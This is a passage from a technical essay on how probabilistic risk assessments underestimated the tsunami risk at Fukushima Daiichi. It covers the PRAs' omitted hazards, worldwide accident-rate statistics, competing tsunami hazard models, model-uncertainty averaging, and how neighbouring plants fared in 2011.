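The earlier example of an imaginary plant shows how strongly such assumptions affect the result. The plant's grid supply and its own generators fail together 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. If the grid stays down in only 5 percent of these cases, the frequency of a lasting blackout falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the neighbouring reactor's generators also fail in only 1 case out of 1,000, independently of the first set, the frequency falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. This matches the estimate for Unit 1 only by coincidence, because TEPCO's model was far more detailed and used its own inputs.

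If an earthquake brings down the grid for days and causes a flood that disables both sets of generators, every small fraction in the product becomes 1. A lasting blackout is then as frequent as the flood.

### How the tsunami broke the conditions

The 2011 accident began with an external event, which the PRAs did not cover. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and grid power had still not returned when the tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. A 95 percent chance of recovery within half an hour may be realistic for ordinary faults, but a large earthquake can damage power lines and substations across a region.

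The tsunami flooded neighbouring reactors together, so no neighbouring unit could supply Units 1, 2 and 3 with power. Unit 5 could get power from Unit 6 through a cable, because a diesel generator at Unit 6 was still running. The backup that TEPCO had assumed therefore worked only where the flood had spared a generator.

The analysts also treated each reactor separately, which left out how one accident could make another worse. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. Vehicles with mobile power supplies began to reach the site about six hours after the blackout, but workers did not complete the first connection, to a system in Unit 2, until the afternoon of 12 March. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and its connections. An analysis of Unit 2 alone could not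 have included that explosion. TEPCO conceded in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that it had not designed its emergency organisation for simultaneous disasters at several reactors.

The PRAs also relied on operators to open vents if pressure rose too far in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. For Unit 6, the analysts put the chance of a mistake at 1.9 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 500. The plant had no procedure for venting after the loss of all power, compressed air, lighting and instruments, and the IAEA found that the estimate did not adequately allow for such conditions.

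### A figure with a narrow scope

No published probability of core damage at Fukushima Daiichi covered tsunamis. TEPCO's "core damage frequency" applied only to internal events, in one reactor at a time, usually with power available from a neighbouring reactor. The accident exposed this narrow scope, which readers could easily miss because the term sounds as if it covers damage from any cause. The accident did not refute a probabilistic guarantee against tsunamis, because TEPCO had never given one, and it did not show that internal events damage cores more often than once in a million years.

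The results of these limited PRAs could also give too much reassurance to people who knew the details. The IAEA found that the results added to confidence in the plant's safety. TEPCO later wrote that its nuclear division had prepared poorly for accidents partly because it assumed that safety was "already guaranteed".

TEPCO said it had omitted tsunamis because the uncertainties were large and there was no established method. Japan had no guidelines for tsunami PRAs at the time, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan finished one only in December 2011. But the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government agency, had issued a report on developing such a method. The report assumed that, without extra flood protection, a safety function fails completely once water rises above its equipment. The IAEA rejects uncertainty as a reason to leave out a hazard, since reporting uncertainty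 is a normal part of a PRA. It argues that even a basic tsunami PRA would have put the core damage frequency above its target of 10⁻⁴, because so much of the electrical equipment was on the lower levels of the turbine buildings.

This weakness had already appeared without a tsunami in 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe in Unit 1's turbine building at 20 cubic metres an hour and entered a diesel generator room through the door and cable openings. The IAEA concludes that floods disabling the generators, batteries and switchgear had a frequency of at least 10⁻³ per reactor-year, about 25,000 times TEPCO's total core damage frequency for Unit 1. This estimate is rough because the leak flooded only one generator room. Even if it is a hundred times too high, the core damage frequency from internal floods alone would still be many times TEPCO's total for any of the four units.

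### What risk analysts had left out

In the weeks after the accident, the risk analyst Woody Epstein, a visiting researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, asked colleagues how it should change their methods. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, collected their answers. The survey was informal, and later investigations have overtaken parts of its account of the accident. Its list of omissions has lasted better, because it concerns the analysts' own practice:

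- Analysts who included earthquakes usually left out the tsunamis that earthquakes cause.
- They calculated risk for one reactor at a time, although an earthquake or flood can damage every reactor at a site. One of Epstein's contacts, a former member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, proposed also calculating the risk per site.
- They generally followed an accident for only 24 hours and assumed that other ways of coping would be available by then. At Fukushima Daiichi, the first connection to a mobile power supply took about that long, and the explosion soon destroyed it.
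- They rarely included aftershocks, which can break equipment that the main earthquake has weakened.

Epstein's contacts also mentioned fires in spent fuel storage, hydrogen from partly exposed fuel, and ground movement that lowers a seawall. The models also left out the risks of the recovery work, which tired and poorly trained workers may have to do.

Epstein also estimated how the omitted tsunami risk would affect the core damage frequency. Some analysts argued that an earthquake and tsunami like those of 2011 occur 9 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. If that is right and such events always lead to core damage, the core damage frequency is at least nine times the 10⁻⁴ benchmark.

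Some US analysts had the same habits. Epstein found that two Californian plants, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, were each designed for a chosen worst-case tsunami, but that their PRAs did not include a wave that overcame the defences. As late as 2014, the National Research Council reported that only a few US plants had PRAs that covered external floods.

Siu, Compton and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later compiled a longer list and divided it into "reminders", which existing methods could probably handle if analysts used them properly, and "challenges", for which the methods were still inadequate. They classed excluding a hazard too early as a reminder. Earthquakes that cause tsunamis, accidents at several reactors, long accidents and repeated shocks were still challenges five years after the accident. Analysts could therefore have put tsunamis on the list of hazards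 before 2011, but they would have struggled to model everything that followed from one.

Some simplifications make a plant look more dangerous than it is. Siu, Compton and colleagues criticise "game over" models, in which any flood above a certain height destroys the core, because they ignore watertight doors and emergency repairs. TEPCO's PRAs did not count fire engines as a way to pump in water. These conservative errors were far too small to offset the omission of floods from the estimates.

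### The worldwide record

Epstein also raised the "thorny issue" of how analysts could defend their estimates statistically after severe accidents at several reactors. The simplest statistical estimate divides the number of core damage accidents by the total reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues, answering critics of PRA, collected estimates of this kind published after Fukushima. These estimates range from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or 100 to 2,000 times the 10⁻⁶ that TEPCO's PRAs gave.

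The result depends on what the researcher counts:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide count, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Same researcher a year later, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Only the highest severity level: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
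| Only boiling water reactors with two older containment types | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Fukushima can count as one accident or three, depending partly on the definition. Three cores melted, which supports counting three in a rate per reactor, but the formula treats accidents as independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The highest rate in the table is based entirely on those three meltdowns. Definitions of core damage also vary, from overheated fuel to a melted core.

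The number of accidents is also small. For the count of six, Siu and colleagues calculated a 90 percent range of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴. US plants had one such accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which gives a range of 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴. The typical US plant's PRA estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ falls inside that range, so it is consistent with the US record.

The worldwide record contradicts the idea that a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year is typical. If every reactor had that frequency, the chance of at least one accident in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 1.4 percent, and the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 1 in 2 million. This applies only to the average, and a particular reactor may be much safer or more dangerous.

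Siu and colleagues' main reply to the critics is that a worldwide rate is informative about one plant only if the plants are "exchangeable", meaning they share the same design and operating conditions. Real plants differ in their cooling systems, the number and position of their generators, and the hazards at their sites. They also change over time, often because of an accident or a PRA. Studies from the mid-1990s implied roughly one core damage accident per century across a US fleet of 100 reactors, and more recent estimates imply about half that rate. NRC staff used the same reasoning as Siu and colleagues in 2015, when a member of the public objected that the licence renewal for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not use the worldwide rate.

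The reply is correct, but it leaves an estimate for a single plant almost impossible to test by experience, since a record without accidents is weak evidence about rare ones. Confidence in a figure of 10⁻⁶ therefore has to come from examining the model behind it. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the worldwide rate and PRA estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their usual practices. They also recommend comparing the causes of real accidents with those in the model. TEPCO's PRAs do badly in that comparison because they contained no event that could disable several neighbouring reactors at once.

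### Japanese and American estimates compared

*Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares core damage estimates for Japanese reactors with those for similar reactors elsewhere. It uses results that Japanese operators have had to publish since the accident. Rules introduced in December 2013 require operators to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) every five years. The PRAs for restarted pressurised water reactors now cover earthquakes and tsunamis as well as internal events.

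Narukawa and colleagues compared only the estimates for internal events at full power, which depend less on a plant's location. They covered 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors at six plants and 26 American reactors of the same generation. The Japanese estimates average 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and range from 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. The paper gives an American average of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times as high, but the values it lists for individual American plants average about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times as high. Two of the Japanese reactors, Takahama 3 and 4, have lower estimates than one of the newest American designs.

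Narukawa and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the gap:

- Some American figures include floods that start inside the plant, while the Japanese ones do not. The researchers subtracted these floods wherever they could identify them, and a large gap remained.
- Most of the American estimates are older, from the 2000s and 2010s. Older estimates in the sample were not clearly higher than newer ones.
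- Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for some important equipment, including diesel generators and pumps, by up to a factor of about ten. This probably contributes, but the researchers did not recalculate any PRA with American data.
- Loss of electrical power accounts for much of the estimated risk at many American plants. Even without it, several of them have estimates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ from other causes.
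- Japanese plants have added emergency equipment since 2011, including a separate backup facility. An earlier assessment estimated that the backup facility roughly halved the core damage frequency, and that the other new equipment had a similar effect.

If the last two effects multiply, they could explain a factor of about four, a large part of the gap. Other equipment, such as automatic switching between sources of cooling water, helps explain differences among Japanese reactors, but some American plants have it too.

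Narukawa and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the gap and that the low figures do not directly measure safety. In their view, the figures reflect the analysts' data, assumptions and modelling choices, and how much credit they give to equipment. The evidence for this is partly indirect, because the researchers did not measure how much each factor contributed and could not examine maintenance, human error estimates or the treatment of common-cause failures in detail. Low failure rates could mean that Japanese equipment fails less often or that operators record fewer of its failures.

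The history of the estimates also supports their conclusion. Many of the Japanese reactors have higher core damage frequency estimates now than in 2004, even though operators have added safety equipment since then. That equipment should have lowered the estimates, so the rise suggests that the earlier PRAs were too optimistic. American estimates, by contrast, have tended to fall since the 1990s. Narukawa and colleagues link the early Japanese figures to what George Apostolakis, a risk analyst and former NRC commissioner, called Japan's "10⁻⁶ culture".

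The study does not include Fukushima Daiichi, whose reactors were boiling water reactors. But TEPCO's pre-accident estimates for Units 1 to 4 were 16 to 65 times lower than the current Japanese average. Figures so low would have deserved close scrutiny even as estimates of internal events alone.

Narukawa and colleagues want regulators to use PRAs even when they are incomplete, but ask operators to publish the data, assumptions and uncertainties behind their results. Otherwise, they warn, an operator could use an underestimate of risk to argue that a plant meets a safety goal and therefore needs no further improvements.

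## The same tsunami under two hazard models

To include tsunamis in a PRA, analysts use a hazard curve, which plots annual exceedance probability, the chance that a wave passes a given height in one year, against the height. A design height, such as the 5.7 metres that TEPCO adopted in 2002, has no probability attached, so analysts need the curve to estimate how likely a higher wave is. The curve depends on which earthquakes they consider possible. After the accident, researchers drew two curves for the same point off Fukushima, both as of 10 March 2011, the day before the tsunami. For a wave like the one that came, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about a thousand.

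### How analysts build a hazard curve

*Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method* (Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Analysts choose a point on the coast or at sea and identify the areas of seabed where an earthquake could send a large tsunami towards it. For each area they define a set of possible earthquakes by location, size and amount of slip, and estimate how often each one happens. They treat an earthquake as equally likely in every year if they know only the average interval between earthquakes, but if records also give the date of the last one, they can let the probability grow with the time elapsed. They then use a computer to simulate the wave from each earthquake to the chosen point, as in the civil engineers' method for design heights.

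The real wave will not match the simulated one exactly, so analysts treat the simulated height as a median and assume that the logarithm of the real height follows a bell curve around it, with a spread called β. They estimate β from past tsunamis by comparing simulated heights with the marks the water left along a coast. As Sugino and Iwabuchi (2018) point out in *Proposal for Methods and Models on Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment*, β should describe how much the height at one place would vary if the same earthquake happened many times, but no place has enough tsunamis on record to measure that. Analysts compromise by assuming that heights vary over time as much as they do from place to place.

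In simplified form, the hazard curve is a sum over all the earthquakes on the list:

λ(h) = Σᵢ νᵢ × [1 − Φ(ln(h/hᵢ)/β)]

Here λ(h) is the yearly frequency of waves higher than h, νᵢ is the frequency of earthquake i, and hᵢ is its simulated wave height. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the term in square brackets is the probability that the real wave exceeds h if that earthquake happens. For rare events, λ(h) is nearly equal to the annual exceedance probability.

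Suppose an earthquake happens once in 1,000 years, its simulated wave is 5 metres high, and β is 0.3. The actual wave then has a 14 percent chance of exceeding 6.9 metres, which adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year to the curve at that height. If the simulated wave is only 3 metres high, the chance is 0.3 percent and the contribution falls to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The curve therefore drops very steeply above the simulated heights if the list contains only earthquakes with low waves.

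β covers randomness, which more research would not remove. Analysts deal with disagreement and ignorance in a logic tree, which has a fork for each disputed question, such as how large the earthquakes in a zone can be or how often they recur. Each branch at a fork represents one answer and carries a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. A path through the whole tree produces one complete hazard curve, and its weight is the product of the weights along the way. If an analyst gives one answer a weight of 0.4 and a later answer 0.5, the path through both has a weight of 0.2.

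In *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, Annaka, Satake and colleagues applied this method to the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. Some of them were engineers from TEPCO and an affiliated company, and Satake later modelled the Jogan earthquake. They simulated 540 tsunamis from nearby earthquakes and 75 from South America. The tree had more than a billion paths, so they sampled them at random. Where a fork reflected differences of judgement, they set the weights by surveying 35 people, including earthquake and tsunami experts. They based the weights for the intervals between earthquakes on the statistical error in the data.

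A logic-tree study produces a weighted average curve and a set of percentile curves, which show how much the results differ between paths. Even a billion paths only combine the answers that the analysts supplied, and the right answer may not be among them. Annaka and colleagues modelled large earthquakes as "characteristic", meaning that they recur in the same place at a similar size, which was also the prevailing view of the Japan Trench. Epstein, a risk analyst who surveyed colleagues after the accident, considered the logic-tree method "very questionable" because it could lead analysts to ignore extreme events.

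### TEPCO's trial study

In July 2006, TEPCO presented a trial application of the method at a nuclear engineering conference in Miami. In the paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, Takeda, Annaka and colleagues (2006) warned that a tsunami may still exceed the design height because of the uncertainties about tsunamis. They considered it worthwhile to study what happens beyond the design basis, and illustrated the uncertainty with an average curve and five percentile curves.

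The warning came from inside TEPCO almost five years before the accident, but the company did not turn the hazard curves into an estimate of core damage. Such an estimate requires analysts to determine how likely each piece of equipment is to fail at a given water level, and then which combinations of failures lead to core damage. Takeda and colleagues wrote that the methods for both steps were still under development.

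TEPCO also did not use the new method to set its defences. A former member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told Epstein that TEPCO had followed the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' deterministic procedure but not the probabilistic one, because the society had not yet accepted it. Epstein asked a TEPCO analyst why the company had not made rough upper and lower estimates in the meantime. The analyst answered that the guidelines did not include them.

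A mistaken figure from the 2006 work later circulated among risk analysts. At a conference in South Korea in March 2012, Woody Epstein used a slide from a 2011 American Nuclear Society meeting to claim that TEPCO had expected a tsunami above 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi about once in 400 years. He withdrew the claim in an online correction (Epstein 2012). The curve on the slide was for Yamada, a town on the Sanriku coast, where hundreds of small bays and inlets amplify tsunamis.

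### Two lists of earthquakes

Sugino and colleagues wanted to know how much a hazard curve depends on the list of earthquakes used to calculate it. Sugino and Iwabuchi worked for the secretariat of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the regulator Japan set up after the accident, and Imamura is a tsunami researcher at Tohoku University. They chose an arbitrary point off the coast of Fukushima, where the sea is 150 metres deep, and calculated its hazard curve with two models.

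The older approach, here called the capped model, uses earthquakes like those in the civil engineers' method. The faults slip evenly, and earthquake sizes are limited to about the largest on record in each zone. The researchers took these earthquakes from the government's long-term forecasts, so the model is not artificially weak. It includes tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench, as the forecasts do, although TEPCO had declined to adopt them for its design height.

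In the newer approach, here called the joint-rupture model, neighbouring parts of the plate boundary can break together. The researchers divided the boundary along the Japan Trench and its northern continuation, the Chishima Trench, into 22 segments. They combined adjacent segments into 93 possible earthquakes, with magnitudes from 7.9 to 9.6. The size of each earthquake follows from the area that breaks:

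M₀ = 16/(7π^1.5) × Δσ × S^1.5

M₀ is the seismic moment, S is the rupture area, and Δσ is the drop in stress on the fault, which the researchers set at 3.1 megapascals. The formula gives a magnitude of 9.0 for the 2011 earthquake, which broke an area of about 450 by 200 kilometres. It gives only 8.0 for an area of 200 by 50 kilometres, which government forecasters had assumed for a tsunami earthquake. The largest possible earthquake in a model therefore depends largely on whether the analyst allows fault segments to rupture together.

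The joint-rupture model also concentrates the slip. In earthquakes of magnitude 8.9 or more, 15 percent of the fault slips three times as far as the average. The researchers usually placed this section next to the trench, where the plate can move more freely. Slip there can exceed 30 metres, which lifts the seabed and the water above it much higher than the average slip would.

| | Capped model | Joint-rupture model |
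|---|---|---|
| Wave height with an annual exceedance probability of 10⁻³ | about 2 m | about 4 m |
| Wave height at 10⁻⁴ | 3–3.5 m | 15–16 m |
| Wave height at 10⁻⁵ | 4.5–5 m | about 25 m |
| Annual exceedance probability of a 6.9 m wave | below 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻³ |

A simulation of the 2011 tsunami gave a height of 6.9 metres at the chosen point. Such a wave comes less than once in a million years in the capped model but, according to Sugino and colleagues, about once in a thousand years in the joint-rupture model.

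The second figure is approximate. In the joint-rupture model, the probability is 10⁻³ for a wave of about 4 metres and 10⁻⁴ for one of about 16 metres, so the probability for 6.9 metres must lie between those values. Interpolation gives roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴, or once in 2,000 years. Even so, the two models differ by a factor of at least several hundred.

The heights also apply only to the offshore point. Sugino and Iwabuchi caution that waves grow as they enter shallow water, and the 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high when it reached the plant. If smaller waves grow in the same proportion, a wave that just reaches the 10-metre ground level of Units 1 to 4 would be about 5.3 metres high offshore. The capped model gives such a wave a frequency somewhat below 10⁻⁵ a year, and the joint-rupture model gives it one between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. This scaling is crude, but it suggests that the models differ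 by closer to a hundredfold on how often the sea would reach the reactor buildings, and by more than that on a wave as high as the one in 2011.

### What came from hindsight

The joint-rupture model is dated 10 March 2011, but nobody had built it by then. The official models did not include an earthquake that crossed many zones and exceeded everything on record. However, the capped model already lets two neighbouring zones off Miyagi, north of Fukushima, break together, because the government's forecasters had considered it. The studies from 2007 and 2008 had also raised the possibility of magnitude 9 earthquakes. Sugino and Iwabuchi write that the idea of allowing for joint ruptures and extremely large slip did not exist before the tsunami, which is an overstatement as far as joint ruptures are concerned.

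The slip pattern relies much more on hindsight. The researchers analysed several reconstructions of the 2011 earthquake. They started with the parts of the fault that slipped most and added others until the average slip of the selected area fell to twice that of the whole fault. This area made up 37 to 44 percent of the fault, compared with 28 to 33 percent in other earthquakes of about magnitude 9. They set the share at 40 percent in the new model, which is within the range for 2011 but above the range for the others. They also tested the model against the heights that the 2011 tsunami reached along the coast, and took their values of β from that comparison. The 2011 tsunami therefore cannot count as independent evidence for the model.

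The earthquake rates owe less to 2011. For earthquakes without a known history, the researchers used the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule that earthquakes become rarer by a constant factor with each step in magnitude. They fitted it to earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 between January 1980 and February 2011:

log₁₀ N = 7.07 − 1.08 M

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more along both trenches. For magnitude 9 or more, N is 0.0022, or about one earthquake every 450 years, though only some of these would send a high wave to Fukushima. Anyone with the earthquake catalogue could have done this calculation before the accident.

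Extrapolating from smaller earthquakes would not have settled the dispute over whether magnitude 9 earthquakes were possible on that coast, because the fitted line continues to any magnitude. The extrapolated rate roughly agrees with the official estimate for earthquakes like the one in 2011, but officials made that estimate after the event. Sugino and Iwabuchi acknowledge that the extrapolated rates are very uncertain, but they did not include this uncertainty in their curve. Sugino and Abe (2022) later proposed a method that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty in the formula for earthquake size, and applied it to the same stretch of sea.

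The new curve also has a weakness at its upper end, at probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and below. The most important source there is a single earthquake that breaks both trenches at once, and experts disagree about whether that can happen. Sugino and Iwabuchi say that such a dispute ideally belongs in the logic tree, but in this example they assumed that the earthquake is possible and used a tree with 12 paths that branches only on β. The heights of 16 and 25 metres therefore depend on that disputed assumption, just as the low heights in the capped model depend on the historical record.

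The comparison is thus strong evidence that the choice of earthquakes in a hazard model can change the estimated probability of a tsunami by orders of magnitude, but weaker evidence of what a careful analyst would have calculated in early 2011.

### Three tsunamis in 2,800 years

Epstein estimated the frequency of large tsunamis from geological evidence, without modelling earthquakes. Studies of the plain around Sendai, published between 2001 and 2007, had found traces of three very large tsunamis. The first struck between 910 and 670 BCE, the second between 140 BCE and 150 CE, and the third, the Jogan tsunami, in 869 CE. Epstein assumed that all three had reached about 8 metres.

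Three events between 790 BCE and 2010 give a simple rate of 3/2,800, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³ a year. Epstein used Bayes' theorem instead, which combines a starting belief with the evidence and also shows how uncertain the result is. He began by treating all rates between one in 10,000 years and one in 100 years as equally plausible. The chance of seeing exactly three events in 2,800 years at a rate λ is proportional to λ³e^(−2800λ). With a flat starting belief, the updated belief has the same shape, and its average is:

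(3 + 1)/2,800 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³ per year

The estimated rate is about once in 700 years, with a 90 percent range from 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻³ per year. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per year, as in the capped model, would make three such events in 2,800 years almost impossible.

Epstein's average is close to the joint-rupture model's figure of about 10⁻³, but his is for tsunamis that reach 8 metres somewhere on the Sendai plain, while the model's is for a 6.9-metre wave at one point in deeper water to the south. The studies he used suggested that the Jogan tsunami was only about 4 metres high at Fukushima Daiichi, below TEPCO's design height. Epstein argued that a plant should prepare for the highest flood known in the wider region, because nobody can predict where along the fault the next rupture will be worst.

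Epstein then estimated that such tsunamis would cause core damage at a rate of around 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, five times the usual benchmark. This estimate is doubtful because he assumed that an 8-metre flood would "surely" overrun the seawall and destroy the diesel generators, but the ground around Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. An 8-metre flood would have swamped the seawater pumps, which is serious, but it might not have reached the generators. Epstein himself called his calculations "rough, first cuts".

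He also tried the opposite assumption, that only the last 400 years are relevant. The record for that period contains no tsunami of this size on that coast. The average rate was higher, at 2.3 × 10⁻³, because such a short record hardly changes the starting belief. The 90 percent range ran from 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.7 × 10⁻³, a factor of more than 200, so the record was compatible with almost any view of the danger, including one in which large tsunamis were fairly frequent.

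The long record of deposits is more informative, and it does not depend on the 2011 wave, although Epstein analysed it only afterwards. TEPCO could not have used it to calculate a reliable probability for a 13-metre wave at its plant, but it was a reason to doubt any model that treated very large tsunamis on that part of the coast as practically impossible.

### Averaging over the models

An analyst on 10 March 2011 would not have known which model was right. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg describe how to account for this kind of uncertainty when estimating catastrophic risks. Their test case was the calculations meant to show that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. They argue that the probability an expert calculates is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The argument may rest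 on a false theory, an unsuitable model or an arithmetic mistake.

The full probability follows from two basic rules. The model is either right or wrong, so the probability of harm is the sum over both cases:

P(harm) = P(harm and model right) + P(harm and model wrong)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applied to each term, this gives:

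P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

A published risk estimate is normally only P(harm | model right). This equals P(harm) if the model is certain to be right, or if harm is just as likely when the model is wrong.

For the Fukushima comparison, let harm mean a wave like the one in 2011, and suppose that either the capped model or the joint-rupture model is right. An analyst who is 90 percent confident in the capped model gets:

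P(harm) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 + 10⁻³ × 0.1 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The result is a hundred times the capped model's figure, even though the analyst strongly favours that model. More than 99 percent of it comes from the term for the capped model being wrong. Refining the capped model until its figure fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ would lower the total by less than 1 percent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg conclude that an estimate is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the estimate itself. The same applies to any guarantee that depends on a model, including a guarantee derived from an AI system's world model.

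| Weight on the joint-rupture model | Combined probability per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The table uses 10⁻³ for the joint-rupture model. Using the interpolated value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ instead would roughly halve the figures in the last three rows.

The average curve from a logic tree is the same calculation with more branches. Percentile curves are a poor guide in such a case. With a weight of 10 percent on the joint-rupture model, the median and the 84th percentile are both still 10⁻⁶, while the 95th percentile is 10⁻³. A reader who looked only at the median would miss the disagreement between the models.

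### Whether the weight is only a guess

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure the 10 percent. There is only one Japan Trench, and the capped model is either adequate for it or not, so the 10 percent is not a frequency. A questionnaire like the one Annaka and colleagues used records what experts believe, and experts who learned from the same short record may share the same mistake. Before 2011, many would probably have given a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima a weight far below 10 percent. Opinion determines most of the combined figure, even though it looks like a calculation.

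The usual reply is that leaving the second model out is still a guess, because it gives that model a weight of exactly zero. That is a more extreme opinion than 10 percent or 1 percent and much harder to defend, and it tends to go unnoticed because nobody has to write the zero down. In a January 2011 table that Epstein reproduces, a national research institute did write down a zero, putting the chance of very strong earthquake shaking at Fukushima Daiichi within 30 years at 0.0 percent. Epstein assumed that this was a small number rounded down, and called zero "a dangerous number to present".

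The reply is right about the zero weight, but it does not establish the correct one. The same reasoning would support giving some weight to every alarming model anyone can invent, and with enough of these an analyst could make any plant look dangerous. The weight has to be based on evidence. In this case there was some, since earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck other plate boundaries, most recently off Sumatra in 2004, and sand layers near Sendai recorded very large tsunamis. The sand layers were also evidence against a model with such tsunamis every century, which would have predicted far more than three in 2,800 years.

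The formula also assumes that the joint-rupture model covers everything that could be wrong with the capped one. But "model wrong" includes errors nobody has described, some of which would make the risk smaller. The 10⁻⁴ result therefore illustrates how sensitive the estimate is, but it is a poor measure of the actual danger.

An analyst can avoid choosing a weight for each model by calculating how much confidence in the capped model a low estimate requires. If the joint-rupture model gives 10⁻³ a year, keeping the combined probability below 10⁻⁵ requires more than 99 percent confidence in the capped model. Keeping it within a factor of two of the original 10⁻⁶ would require 99.9 percent confidence that a few centuries of records already included earthquakes about as large as that coast could produce.

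## Other plants, and protection beyond the design basis

A tsunami higher than the design height does not always lead to a meltdown. According to the National Research Council, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami affected five nuclear plants with 15 reactors in total, 11 of them running. The northernmost plant, Higashidori, had no fuel in its only reactor and suffered no damage. The other four had to cool hot reactors after losing some or all of their grid connections, and only Fukushima Daiichi failed to do so.

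### Four plants on the same day

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Tokai Daini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from epicentre | 80 km | 150 km | 160 km | 260 km |
| Assumed tsunami height in 2011 | 13.6 m | 6.1 m | 5.2 m | 5.7 m |
| Wave height | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m | 5.4 m |
| Ground level | 14.8 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 12 m | 8 m |
| Flooding | Main site dry, one basement flooded | Up to 5.5 m deep around Units 1–4 | 2–3 m deep near Unit 1 | Main site dry, one pump area flooded |
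| Surviving power | One grid line, three diesel generators | One diesel generator, at Unit 6 | One grid line, batteries, one diesel generator at Unit 3 | Two diesel generators |
| Outcome | All reactors cold by 12 March | Three meltdowns | All reactors cold by 15 March | Reactor cold on 15 March |

Onagawa was the closest plant to the epicentre and received a wave as high as the one at Daiichi. When its operator, Tohoku Electric, applied to build the first reactor in 1970, it expected a tsunami of about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's prediction, but it put the reactors at 14.8 metres. This left a margin of nearly 12 metres, compared with TEPCO's 7. Tohoku Electric later raised its estimate to 9.1 metres, and in 2002 the civil engineers' method gave 13.6 metres. The same method gave a much lower figure for Daiichi, which lacked Onagawa's record of very high tsunamis.

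The site's margin was smaller than these figures suggest, because the earthquake lowered the land there by about a metre and the water came within roughly 80 centimetres of the ground on which the reactors stood. Some water also got into the basement of Unit 2's reactor building, where it flooded cooling pumps and stopped two of the plant's five running generators. The National Research Council fairly attributes the outcome to good design, but if the wave had been one metre higher, safety would have depended much more on the rest of that design.

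Tokai Daini had a narrower escape. Its operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had protected the seawater pumps with a wall about 4.9 metres high. In 2007 the prefecture published a tsunami estimate of 5.7 metres for the site, and the company raised the wall to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres. Workers had not yet sealed all the openings in one part of the wall, so water got in and one generator lost its cooling. The plant had no grid power until 13 March. With the old wall, it would probably have lost its other seawater-cooled generators too.

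TEPCO's assumption failed at Fukushima Daini as well as at Daiichi. The ground at Daini was higher than the wave, but water ran up the southern end of the site and disabled most of the emergency generators and seawater pumps. Of the plant's four grid lines, one was out for maintenance and the earthquake cut two more. The fourth kept the control room instruments working. Over the next 36 hours, workers replaced pump motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable. They prepared to vent the reactor containments but restored cooling before venting became necessary.

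Designers choose how many grid lines serve a plant, but which lines survive an earthquake is largely a matter of chance. The National Research Council believes the outcome at Daini could have been far worse without its last working line. The repairs at Daini took skill, and workers at Daiichi had to attempt similar repairs without working instruments.

Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi also avoided core damage. They stood on higher ground, and the Unit 6 generator that supplied them was air-cooled, so it kept running without the seawater pumps. Both reactors were already shut down for inspection and produced less heat, which gave the operators more time.

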